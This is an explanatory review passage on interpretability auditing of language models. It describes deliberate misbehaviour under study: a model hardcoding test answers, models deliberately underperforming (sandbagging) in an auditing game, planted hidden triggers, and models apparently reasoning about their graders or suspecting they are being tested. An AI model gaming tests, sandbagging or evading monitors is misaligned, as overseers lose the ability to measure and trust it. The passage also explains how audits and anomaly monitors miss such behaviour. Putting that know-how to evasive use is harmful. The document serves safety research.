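A tool's user can also fail to make use of good evidence. One model cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the expected results. The autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have learned more from the same features, so a task score measures the explanation and its user together.

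How easily a flaw can be detected also depends on how it got into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to show harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the quirk was far easier to detect from some models' activations than from others'. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training, which is probably more realistic than adding it afterwards, often made it harder to detect. Teaching the quirk to a fresh model through another model's outputs usually made it much harder to detect.

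Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason. Narrow training on a quirk leaves traces of it even in unrelated conversations, so an auditor can look for concepts that do not belong there. But a naturally occurring behaviour often depends on something in the prompt, which does not look out of place.

Audit results can also mostly reflect how openly a model reveals its flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited 163 models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. Black-box audits found the bias more often in models that put it into words more often (a correlation of 0.79), and the pattern was similar when the agent also had interpretability tools.

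Audit scores can reveal problems that a training curve would not. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether these autoencoders help uncover hidden knowledge, answers influenced by a misleading hint, and silent fabrications. Performance on every test improved early in training, but performance on some tests got worse with further training.

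### When some of the models are innocent

Most of these audits test only models that have the problem, so they cannot measure false positives. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also tests models without it. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests (sandbagging), while the other three did not but had odd, harmless behaviors. A second team then spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbagging models, using transcripts, prompting and probes (simple classifiers trained on activations).

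The team classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. They would have been right about three if they had called every model honest. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to harmless habits, and the team had trouble deciding how far to trust them.

After another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, the team got two right. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A developer who only needs to know a model's true abilities may not need an explanation of why the model was hiding them.

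Five models and one team are too few to estimate how often audits fail. But the design is closer to a real safety decision than one in which every model has the problem the auditors are looking for.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple classifiers

Other researchers have tested whether sparse autoencoders improve on the simplest method available. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the best-known negative result in 2025. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and tested them on different jailbreaks from those in the training data. They expected autoencoder features to do well on the new jailbreaks, since a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

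An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was nearly perfect even on new jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also performed worse than one trained on the original activations. This suggests that the reconstruction had discarded information about harmful intent, which is a risk when that information lies along a direction with little variance. The team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders, partly because of this result and partly because other groups had found similar ones.

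*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a test on difficult classification problems. Combinations of sparse autoencoders and simple classifiers did not consistently beat combinations of simple classifiers alone. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness on such tasks.

The features did help Smith and colleagues in another way, by exposing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as final brackets, that a classifier could have exploited. Fixing the data improved the comparison for every method, including the linear probe. The researchers thought they might have found the problem without an autoencoder given more time, but this is the kind of help one would expect from an explanation. A linear probe can detect harmful intent without showing how the model represents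 it or what else affects the probe's output.

### Normal behaviour for an unusual reason

ARC has proposed a task called mechanistic anomaly detection, for which an explanation seems more necessary. The aim is to flag inputs on which a model behaves normally for an unusual reason. In one of ARC's examples, a model predicts that a security camera will keep showing a diamond in its vault. Normally it predicts this because the diamond will still be there. If someone plans to tamper with the camera, the model may make the same prediction for a different reason, so the prediction alone wouldn't reveal that anything was wrong.

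The method has three steps:

1. Collect inputs on which people trust the model's behaviour.
2. Explain why the model behaves as it does on those inputs.
3. For each new input, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the output, and flag the input if it does not.

One possible check is to run only the explained parts of the model and compare their output with the full model's. The explanation in the earlier example omits the one-in-100,000 trigger, so a monitor that made this comparison would catch the trigger even if nobody knew it existed.

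The monitor would miss the trigger if it also occurred in the trusted inputs and became part of the explanation, or if it worked through the same mechanism as ordinary behaviour. False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Suppose the explanation also fails on 1% of ordinary inputs. Out of a billion queries a day, the monitor would flag about 10 million ordinary ones and 10,000 triggered ones, so about one flag in 1,000 would be real. For half of the flags to be real, the explanation could fail on only about one ordinary input in 100,000.

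This would make a good task-based score. Researchers could plant triggers and measure the share that the monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. A researcher who explained another ordinary mechanism would reduce the false alarms and get credit. Some alarms would remain even with a perfect explanation of the trusted inputs, because most unusual reasons are harmless.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

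The negative results have intensified a dispute about what interpretability research should aim for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the statement by Google DeepMind's team, recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probes. It recommends developing more complex methods only if those fail. It also supports exploratory work, as long as the work has a time limit and ends with a task that tests whether it produced anything useful.

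Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this with Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can detect that it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and wanted a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. On this view, an incomplete explanation can still be valuable, and we find out whether it is by using it.

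The case for more ambitious work is that such tests favour methods that involve no understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods avoid, but has to beat them on the same tasks. The work that survives is then whatever improves the metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, another critic adds that breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how people will use them; Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it.

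Both sides also have to decide how much understanding is enough. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant points out that GPT-2 small already gets most of the way from a crude baseline to GPT-4's loss. So an explanation of GPT-4 could recover most of the loss without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2 small. The participant estimates that explaining less than about 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, and wants roughly 99%. The other thinks 99% is unrealistic and that explaining an important part can be enough, but suspects that ruling out a deceptive feature would take about 99.9%.

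The dialogue also proposes a test that might satisfy both camps. Researchers would choose a task on which a large model is much better than a small one, extract an explanation from the large model, and use it to bring the small model 80% of the way to the large one's performance. The goal is measurable, but a probe could not achieve it, because the explanation would have to capture how the large model does the task.

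A third position is that mechanistic explanation is the wrong goal for such complex systems. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that nobody can reduce terabytes of weights to something a person can understand without losing the edge cases, where many of the risks lie. It recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. The edge-case objection is strong, but it applies just as much to these higher-level descriptions.

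The pragmatic side seems right about claims that explanations are already useful. If a team says its explanations help with audits, those explanations should beat good prompting. But failing such a test is weaker evidence against research that aims to establish something prompting cannot, such as the absence of a hidden mechanism, because the test doesn't measure that.

### From finding a flaw to ruling one out

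In most auditing games, the investigators know that the model has a flaw. A company that wants to release a model needs to know whether that model has any flaw, and a failed search is only modest evidence that it doesn't.

Suppose 10% of models have a serious flaw, and an audit finds it 58% of the time, the best rate in AuditBench, with no false alarms. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

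(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%.

On the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2%. If an audit with that success rate found nothing, the chance that the model had a flaw would fall only from 10% to 8%. The real reduction is uncertain, because nobody knows which planted flaws resemble the ones that training might produce by accident. The AuditBench investigator also had to make ten guesses about every model, so the benchmark does not show how often it would have reported a flaw in a normal one.

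Developers already use interpretability in this harder setting. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) report safety tests that used interpretability tools to investigate questions such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested or was reasoning about its grader. Nobody has an independent answer to these questions, and Anthropic mostly hedges in the cards about how far to trust the tools.

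The tools are most needed, and hardest to check, on such questions. Karvonen and colleagues therefore defend testing them on questions with known answers, even though nobody needs a tool to answer those. A tool that does well on these tests deserves somewhat more trust elsewhere, and there is little reason to rely on a tool that fails them when no one can check its answers. A developer that required a minimum score on such a test before release would also need evidence that the test questions resemble the ones it cannot check.
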